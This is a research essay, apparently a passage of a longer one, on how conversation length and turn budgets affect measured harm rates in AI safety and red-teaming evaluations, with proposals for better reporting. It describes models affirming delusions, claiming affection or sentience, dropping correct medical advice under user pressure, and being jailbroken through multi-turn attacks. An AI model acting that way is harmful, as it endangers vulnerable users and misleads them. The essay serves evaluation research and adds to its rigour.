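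In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved further, by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, but the 50% figure implies that at least a third of the replies in the suicide and self-harm test did not count as safe before the update. Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier rate was at most 66.7% if the 50% is a relative increase, or at most 50% if it means percentage points.

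That is hard to reconcile with "over 95%" unless the two tests differ a lot, which they probably do. OpenAI designed both to be difficult, so neither gives the failure rate in ordinary use. But a high score on one set of long conversations is weak evidence of how a model will score on another.

Some risks appear only across separate conversations. In rare, serious cases, OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short notes about warning signs from earlier conversations. In tests across several conversations, the notes raised safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. A test limited to one conversation can't measure these risks, however many turns it allows.

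### The same messages with a longer history

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of conversation history while keeping the user's messages the same. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. At each user message, the model under test received the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which an AI judge scored. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original log, so the model couldn't change the course of the conversation.

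In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, they added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. With no extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. With 350 extra messages, or roughly 175 turns, it failed in 41.1%. The researchers also estimated the average effect of each 100 extra messages:

| Behaviour | Change per 100 extra messages |
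|---|---|
| Claiming affection for the user or a special bond | About +6 points |
| Endorsing delusions, claiming to be sentient and similar | About +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | About −4 points |
| Sycophancy, such as excessive praise | No clear effect |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | No clear effect |

These estimates adjust for how often the chatbot had behaved the same way earlier in the log, so a longer history seems to matter even apart from the chatbot's tendency to repeat its earlier behavior.

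The finding of no effect on sycophancy is more informative than the finding of no effect on help with violence and self-harm. In the main test, GPT-5.4 helped with violence in 0.7% of the relevant replies and with self-harm in none, so even a doubling would be hard to detect. Its sycophancy rate was about 21%, which left plenty of room for an increase.

The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% is less certain than it looks. Excerpts from near the start of a conversation don't have 350 earlier messages, so they count towards the first figure but not the second, and the remaining conversations may have been harder. Moore and colleagues repeated two other analyses with a fixed set of excerpts, but not this one. The excerpts for this measure also came from only six people.

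Using old logs creates another problem, because most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o. A conversation held with GPT-5.4 from the start might never have reached the same point. But the method may also understate the risk in real products. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the excerpts, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. They expected some drop because they had chosen the excerpts for containing harmful replies, but the original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories that the test left out.

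#### Following its own example

A model's earlier replies may make it harder for the model to change course. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) estimated how messages in real chat logs influenced later expressions of delusion. People tended to cause sharper immediate shifts, while the chatbots' influence lasted longer. The chatbots' influence on their own later messages lasted longest.

A small experiment suggests the same thing. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, interrupted simulated conversations with corrections, such as an instruction at turn 4 to be honest. The models pushed back against the user's claims, but returned to affirming them within a few turns. The models criticised the same claims correctly in isolation, so a single-turn test would have missed the problem. Luthra suspects the models were following their own earlier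 replies, but didn't test this. Most of the corrections were run on only one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, its tests of sensitive conversations typically use very long conversations in which past models have already behaved in undesired ways. Such a test measures whether a model can recover from a conversation that has gone wrong. A failure doesn't show whether the model would have got into that situation by itself, or whether the conversation's length or the earlier bad replies caused the failure.

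### Models that become more cautious

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one message a day. The simulated user begins with mild, odd experiences and gradually becomes psychotic. Four raters judged whether each reply treated the messages as possible signs of a mental health problem.

| Messages sent | Models that had raised a possible mental health problem |
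|---|---|
| 5 | 2 of 15 |
| 10 | 4 of 15 |
| 20 | 5 of 15 |
| 30 | 11 of 15 |

A test that stopped after 20 messages would have missed this change in six of the eleven models. The other four (DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5) never raised the possibility. Their replies became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse, but the models continued to engage with the delusion.

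Models that identified the problem didn't always act on it. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the situation as a mental health problem from day 21, but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave this advice on 28 of the 30 days, including day 3. Sterna and colleagues consider that response premature, so earlier caution isn't necessarily better.

The study can't separate the effect of the number of messages from that of their content, because the messages also became more alarming. A model that changed its approach on day 21 might have done so if message 21 had been the first. Sending that message alone to the same model would help test this. Each model also had only one conversation, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

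*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared five models at different points in a simulated conversation about the belief that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, the study tested them at the first message, after 50 turns and after the full 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores. Sterna and colleagues cite the study as evidence that accumulated context affects different models differently.

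One possible reason for such differences is that extra turns may make a model more careful only if it detects the danger in them. Two cases from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a test with 12-turn conversations, suggest this. In the first, the user spoke of joining the chatbot in its world. The model identified a risk of self-harm and offered crisis contacts, and its replies became more urgent in later turns. In the second, the user presented plans for a cult as a commune or retreat, and the model gave clear instructions as the conversation escalated.

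### Long behavioural tests with Bloom and Petri

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool for measuring how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. One AI model writes scenarios, and an evaluator model plays the user and simulates the results of any tool calls. The conversation continues until it reaches the maximum number of turns or the evaluator decides that the behaviour has appeared. A judge scores the whole transcript from 1 to 10, and the *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

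Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates and worsens a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations with each model and limited each conversation to five turns, so the results don't show what would happen in longer conversations.

Their experiment on length tested a different behaviour, a model's tendency to favour its own work when it should judge neutrally. They ran four Claude models with a limit of 1, 2, 5 or 10 turns. The elicitation rate tended to fall with more than one turn, because the model could correct its biased first choice. Any-turn scoring would still have counted that first choice.

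The ranking of the four models stayed fairly stable across the four limits (Kendall's W = 0.63). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate at every limit.

The appendix describes the effect of length differently, reporting that results levelled off after two turns, while a chart caption for Claude Sonnet 4 describes diminishing returns beyond ten. These descriptions disagree on where the curve flattens and whether it falls first. The evaluator ended 45% of the runs with a 25-turn limit early because it marked the behaviour as present too soon, which could itself have flattened the curve. In separate tests of repeatability, results varied more between runs when the conversations were longer.

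Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from longer audits (Petri's default limit is 30 auditor turns). Each model went through 181 scenarios with two different auditors, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall and rarely deceived users or cooperated with misuse. But the scores cover whole transcripts and aren't broken down by length, so they don't show whether behaviour got worse late in an audit.

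To make the scenarios more realistic, the researchers often moved opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunities. A lower score in a longer test can therefore mean that the model overlooked an opportunity rather than resisted it. A small turn budget could also lower the score by ending the audit before the opportunity arrives.

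### Giving up a correct answer

A user who keeps disagreeing can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, without asking for anything harmful. Li, Krishnan and Padman (*Time-to-Inconsistency*, 2025) asked nine models factual questions from 39 academic subjects. When the first answer was correct, they followed it with up to eight messages that questioned it, appealed to emotion or claimed that experts disagreed. They recorded the first wrong answer and used survival analysis to study its timing.

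In the held-out test data, the model gave up its correct answer in 88 of 140 conversations (63%), after 5.7 rounds on average. If the model had been equally likely to give up in each round while it still held that answer, the average would have been about 3.9 rounds. The chance of giving up therefore seems to have risen in later rounds, but the follow-up messages used different kinds of pressure, so their order may have mattered.

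The researchers also measured how far the user's messages moved from one subject or style to another. Sudden jumps between messages were associated with a higher hazard. Greater total distance over the conversation seemed to be protective, which Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute to the models adapting. But longer conversations have more time to cover distance, so the total may partly reflect the number of rounds, as path length did in Ozmen and Majumdar's data. A second analysis, used to check the result, also relies on whole-conversation totals and could have the same flaw. The paper also describes the conversations with the most total movement as the high-risk group, which contradicts a protective effect.

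The weakness seen with exam questions can cause harm when the correct answer protects someone. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots on WhatsApp with simulated patients, in conversations of up to ten turns. In one example, the chatbot correctly advised emergency care at turn 1. The patient then played down the symptom without giving any new medical information, and the chatbot immediately withdrew its advice. Because it took only one objection, even a short test could have found this failure.

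Still, a model can be consistent and unsafe, as when it affirms a delusion for 30 turns. Changing an answer can also be right, since a triage chatbot should change its advice if the patient reports something new. *Time-to-Inconsistency* is good evidence that pressure over several turns can change a model's answers, but its failure rates are weak evidence of how often users come to harm.

### Why some conversations become long

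In *SIM-UT*, a conversation could end early if the chatbot handed the patient over to a clinician or if the simulated patient was satisfied. The chatbot's replies therefore affected the length of the conversation.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier study of the logs behind DelusionEval, found that real users' conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A chatbot that encourages attachment may therefore help to create long conversations as well as respond badly in them. It's also possible that people who are already attached write more romantic messages and stay longer.

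A test that gives every model the same number of turns can't detect this effect. Most tests are also much shorter than the conversations that caused concern. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compared models' programming interfaces with chat apps, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which simulated users based on Reddit posts, set its conversation length partly to resemble earlier simulations of 15 to 30 turns and partly to limit computing. Some people in the real chat logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months.

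## Should safety claims be reported for a range of turn budgets?

A claim such as "the model gave harmful help in 2% of test conversations" only covers conversations up to a certain length. A safety claim should include the cumulative harm curve, or at least the turn budget, if three premises hold: the measured harm rate depends on the turn budget, people differ in how long they keep trying, and a result at one budget doesn't show what would happen at another.

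There is strong evidence that attack success rates depend on the turn budget, since going from one turn to five usually raised them by tens of percentage points. But PsychJail gained only about half a point from its fourth and fifth turns together, and Bloom's measure of self-preference tended to fall with more than one turn. Readers can't tell that extra turns make little difference in a test unless its results are published for several budgets.

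A result for one turn budget also leaves a wide range of possible results for other budgets. Suppose a test with any-turn scoring finds harm in 12% of conversations with a budget of ten turns. The rate for five turns could be anything from 0% to 12%, and the rate for 20 turns anything from 12% to 100%. Readers can't work out these limits without knowing the turn budget, which is reason enough to publish it, and doing so takes only one sentence. Reporting results for a range of budgets takes more work and is only worth doing if some people are more persistent than others.

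### How long do people persist?

Most chatbot conversations are short, but their length depends on the product and the user. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five products shared through public links. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues asked 300 regular ChatGPT users to donate their chat histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026).

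Two other studies cover more specific settings. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid people to use a chatbot for tasks they chose. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) studied customers' chats with an AI agent at the bank Nubank.

| Conversations | Average turns | Median turns | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.5 | 1 | 3.7% had more than 10 turns |
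| Public links (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues) | 4.6 | 2 | Some had hundreds of turns |
| Regular ChatGPT users (Karnam and colleagues) | 6.0 | – | Standard deviation of 17.8 turns |
| Paid participants (Jin and colleagues) | 4.0 | 4 | – |
| Bank customers (Alcobaça and colleagues) | – | 3 | About 5% had 10 turns or more |

Jin and colleagues appear to count each message as a turn, so the table shows half their figures. None of the samples represents all users. People may share their more interesting conversations, and the paid participants had only ten minutes per task. The average also depends on which conversations in a dataset are analysed. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues report an average of 4.9 turns for Gemini, while *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives 11.2 for the Gemini conversations it analysed from the same dataset.

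A budget of ten turns would cover about 95% of conversations with the free chatbot or the bank's agent. But long conversations account for more of people's use than their number suggests. In the WildChat data, the 3.7% of conversations with more than ten turns must contain at least 16% of all turns, because each has at least 11 and the overall average is only 2.5. The regular ChatGPT users had about 461 conversations each. Even if only 3.7% of those went past ten turns, each person would have had about 17 long conversations.

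People trying to break a model's safeguards can persist for much longer, but researchers usually measure their effort in time. In the study by Li and colleagues, human testers each had up to 30 minutes per harmful behaviour. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, including full-time bug-bounty hunters, to attack a protected system, and the testing took thousands of hours in total.

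The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works across many harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they found one in every system they tested, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. At one message a minute, 7 hours would allow 420 messages, while the highest default among the tools described earlier is 30 turns.

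These times don't translate directly into conversation lengths, since an expert also spends time thinking and may start many conversations. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people may be able to use it in a single message. Many attackers in the WildChat data copied jailbreak prompts that were circulating online. About 211 users sent the most common one a total of 3,903 times.

Persistence therefore ranges from one message to many hours of work, so no single turn budget can represent that range. But the copied prompts suggest that turns may not be the best way to measure persistence.

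### Objections to reporting a curve

#### Long tests cost more

In the token example from the first section, a test with 200 conversations would take about 4.2 million tokens at 10 turns and 39.5 million at 30.

Testing a range of turn budgets may also reveal little. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, 364 of the TAP attack's 670 successes on Claude Fable 5.1 came at the first step. But these steps were rewrites of a request rather than conversation turns, and some conversational attacks succeed mostly in later turns.

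Cost is a good reason not to run every conversation for 30 turns, but it is not a good reason to avoid publishing a curve of results by turn budget. The transcripts of a ten-turn test already provide that curve up to turn 10, unless the attacker plans around the limit.

To test past turn 10, the team could extend a random sample of the conversations. Running 160 conversations for 10 turns and 40 for 30 would take about 11.2 million tokens, or 28% of the tokens needed to run all 200 for 30 turns. The team would have to choose the 40 before seeing any replies to keep the Kaplan-Meier estimate valid. The curve would be imprecise after turn 10. Even if none of those 40 conversations became harmful, the true rate by turn 30 could be as high as 7%.

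#### Fresh attempts can replace turns

An attacker can often start a new conversation instead of continuing an old one, and on some targets this works just as well. A curve of harm against turns per conversation wouldn't show this. Plotting harm against the total number of messages would include both options, but this assumes that it doesn't matter how the attacker divides them among conversations.

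Suppose a *slow-starting* model never fails in the first four turns and has a 10% hazard on every later turn. The table compares it with the steady model from earlier, which has a 5% hazard on every turn. The attacker sends ten messages in each case.

| How the attacker divides ten messages | Steady model | Slow-starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten conversations of 1 turn | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Two conversations of 5 turns | 40.1% | 19.0% |
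| One conversation of 10 turns | 40.1% | 46.9% |

The total number of messages is enough to describe the steady model but not the slow-starting one. A grid with turns on one axis and attempts on the other would describe both. Talokar and colleagues provide a suitable definition of the risk, which is the chance that the attacker succeeds within set limits on the number of strategies and the turns per strategy. However, their curves vary only the number of strategies.

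A team that runs ten separate ten-turn conversations for each request can fill in the whole grid up to ten by ten. It has to run all ten even if the first one succeeds, because stopping early would leave some combinations without data. The attacker also must not carry lessons from one conversation to the next, or some results would come from an attacker with more experience than the grid shows.

#### The attacker and judge matter too

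A different attacker or judge could produce a very different curve for the same model, so even a smooth curve does not show a fixed property of the model. With DialTree, for example, further training raised the attacker's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 from 1.5% to 71%.

Gupta and colleagues found similar effects with Bloom. They had four evaluator models run the same scenarios to compare ordinary models with versions instructed to show an unusual trait. For one trait, growing more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, the difference was about 1 point on the 10-point scale with GPT-5 as the evaluator and about 6 points with the others. In their self-preference tests, the ranking of the four Claude models was less stable when the evaluator's reasoning effort changed (Kendall's W = 0.38) than when the turn limit changed (0.63). Both figures are uncertain because only four models were ranked,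 but they are a reason not to treat turns as the only setting that matters.

Results depend on the attacker and judge whether they are reported as a single percentage or as a curve across turn limits, so this dependence doesn't justify going back to one number. It does support publishing curves for at least two attackers on the same graph, with the judge named. If one curve ends at 1.5% and the other at 71%, readers will not mistake either for the model's true risk. Turn limits are also more practical to vary than the other settings, because researchers can calculate results for several limits from existing transcripts, while a new attacker requires a new test.

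#### Decision-makers need one number

Someone who has to approve a model or choose between two can't always work with a graph. But a curve can supply a single number once they decide whose conversations matter. Suppose 60% of a product's conversations have 1 turn, 36% have 4 and 4% have 30. If the test hazards applied to these users, the average harm rate for the steady model would be

0.60 × 5.0% + 0.36 × 18.5% + 0.04 × 78.5% = 12.8%.

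The first-turn model from earlier would have a rate of 20% for this product, so the steady model would be the safer choice. Against an attacker who always persists for 30 turns, the steady model's rate would be 78.5%, while the first-turn model's would still be 20%. Both comparisons give one number per model, but they measure different risks. The hazards for the first comparison should come from a test with ordinary users' messages, because most users aren't attackers.

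The restricted mean jailbreak discovery that Talokar and colleagues propose is also a single number, but it weights every step up to the limit equally, so it doesn't reflect how often people actually reach each step.

#### Products have other safeguards

Companies can monitor conversations, block replies and ban accounts, so testing the model alone may overstate the product's danger. Conley and Chang say their results describe models without such protections. Zhang and colleagues add that success rates for closed models may already reflect some of the provider's safeguards, which makes it harder to know what a test measured.

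Monitoring affects long conversations most, so this is partly an argument for publishing the curve. Suppose a monitor closes 20% of the steady model's conversations after each harmless turn. The harm rate for one turn stays at 5%, but the rate by turn 30 falls from 78.5% to

0.05 × (1 − 0.76³⁰) / (1 − 0.76) = 20.8%,

where 0.76 is the chance that a conversation passes a turn without harm and stays open (0.95 × 0.80). This calculation requires the hazard at each turn, which a single result for 30 turns doesn't provide. It also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to close dangerous conversations than others, and that the attacker doesn't return with a new account.

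A claim about a product still requires a test of the product. Extra safeguards usually reduce the risk, but a product's instructions or memories could make the model behave worse than it does alone.

### Three proposals for better reporting

Zhang and colleagues recommend that multi-turn tests "report and control budgets explicitly", name the judge and check new judges against existing ones. They define a budget to include the maximum numbers of turns, retries, messages to the target and strategies. Reporting these details would let readers see that one attack had 50 messages per request and another had 10, and would explain many of the differences between published results. But a team could follow the recommendation by testing just one budget, which would not show how the harm rate changes with more turns.

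Conley and Chang want developers to publish single-turn and multi-turn success rates side by side, and to manually review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. They also recommend reporting results separately for each type of attack strategy. They point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework and the EU's AI Act call for adversarial or robustness testing but don't specify whether it should be single-turn or multi-turn.

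Their review rule would identify models whose single-turn scores are a poor guide to their multi-turn results. It flags eight of Cisco's 15 models, five with higher multi-turn rates and three with lower ones. It flags none of the five Claude models, although each one's multi-turn rate was at least three times its single-turn rate. Claude Opus 4.5's rate, for example, rose fivefold, but the increase was only 9 percentage points. Because the rule is based on percentage points, it is least sensitive for the models with the lowest rates.

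The rule also depends on the turn budget, which Conley and Chang's proposal doesn't fix. The steady model has a gap of 13.5 points between one turn and four, and 17.6 points between one turn and five, so it would pass with a budget of four turns but need a review with a budget of five. A gap between two different sets of prompts also can't be attributed to turns alone, as the comparison of Cisco's results showed.

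Gupta and colleagues require a Bloom result to be cited with its *seed configuration*, the file that specifies the behaviour, example transcripts, models and other settings. This is the most complete of the three proposals, since another team could use the file to rerun the test with a different turn limit. However, the file contains no results, so it shows the maximum number of turns but not how many the conversations used, and a reader has to run a new test to learn the effect of a different limit. A rerun also produces different conversations, because the evaluator adapts to the target's replies.

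Gupta and colleagues also ask whether results should be reported "as a function of compute expended on an evaluation". They tested limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns, which comes closer to a curve of results by turn limit than the citation rule requires.

### What 200 harmless conversations show

Suppose a team runs 200 conversations with a budget of 10 turns and finds no harm. If the true harm rate within 10 turns is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

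p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.49%.

Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives a quick approximation of 1.5%. The usual margin-of-error formula, which Conley and Chang use for their results, would give 0% plus or minus 0 here, wrongly suggesting certainty. They warn that it can understate uncertainty in small samples.

The bound of about 1.5% applies to this attacker and to requests like those in the test. It also assumes that the 200 conversations are independent. If the team used only 20 requests and ran ten conversations for each, the evidence could be much weaker. In the extreme case, every conversation about the same request has the same outcome, so there are effectively only 20 observations and the upper bound is 13.9%.

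A model that always fails on turn 11 would pass this test, because the test stops at turn 10. If the chance of failure is the same on every turn and every request, the 2,000 harmless turns give an upper bound of 4.4% on the chance of a failure within 30 turns. That bound depends entirely on the assumption, and the test provides no evidence that later turns are as safe as earlier ones.

### A model statement

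A team could report the result like this, with the names of the models and the set of requests filled in:

> The team tested the model without the product's filters or monitoring. It used 200 different harmful requests, chosen at random from a published set, with one conversation per request. Each conversation had a budget of 10 turns, which the attacker knew, and each turn was an attacker message and the target's reply. The attacker could also delete a refused exchange and try again, up to five times per conversation, without using a turn. It did this 310 times, so the target answered 2,310 messages. Each conversation would have stopped at the first reply the judge marked as harmful. The judge scored every reply, including deleted ones, and marked none, so all 200 conversations reached turn 10. In a separate check against human labels, the judge caught 90 of 100 harmful conversations and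 flagged none of 100 harmless ones. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations within 10 turns is 1.5%, or 1.7% after adjusting for the judge's estimated misses. The team did not test longer conversations or repeated attempts at the same request.

The 1.7% is 1.49% divided by 0.9, the share of harmful conversations that the judge caught. That share is an estimate from 100 conversations, so the bound could be slightly higher.

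The number of turns used matters as well as the budget, because a limit can cut off many conversations without readers noticing. When Alcobaça and colleagues also tested the bank's agent with simulated customers, the conversations had a median of six turns, twice the median for real customers, and an eight-turn limit ended 25.2% of them. If a report includes this share, readers can see how many conversations might have continued.

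If some conversations do become harmful, the statement should include the cumulative harm curve. A short table is enough. In this invented example, the team again runs 200 conversations, and 30 become harmful by turn 10:

| Turn budget | Conversations with harm | Harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 5 | 24 | 12.0% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
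| 10 | 30 | 15.0% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

The overlap between the intervals for two turns and five turns doesn't mean the increase could be zero. Both rows describe the same 200 conversations, and 14 of them had their first harmful reply in turns 3 to 5.
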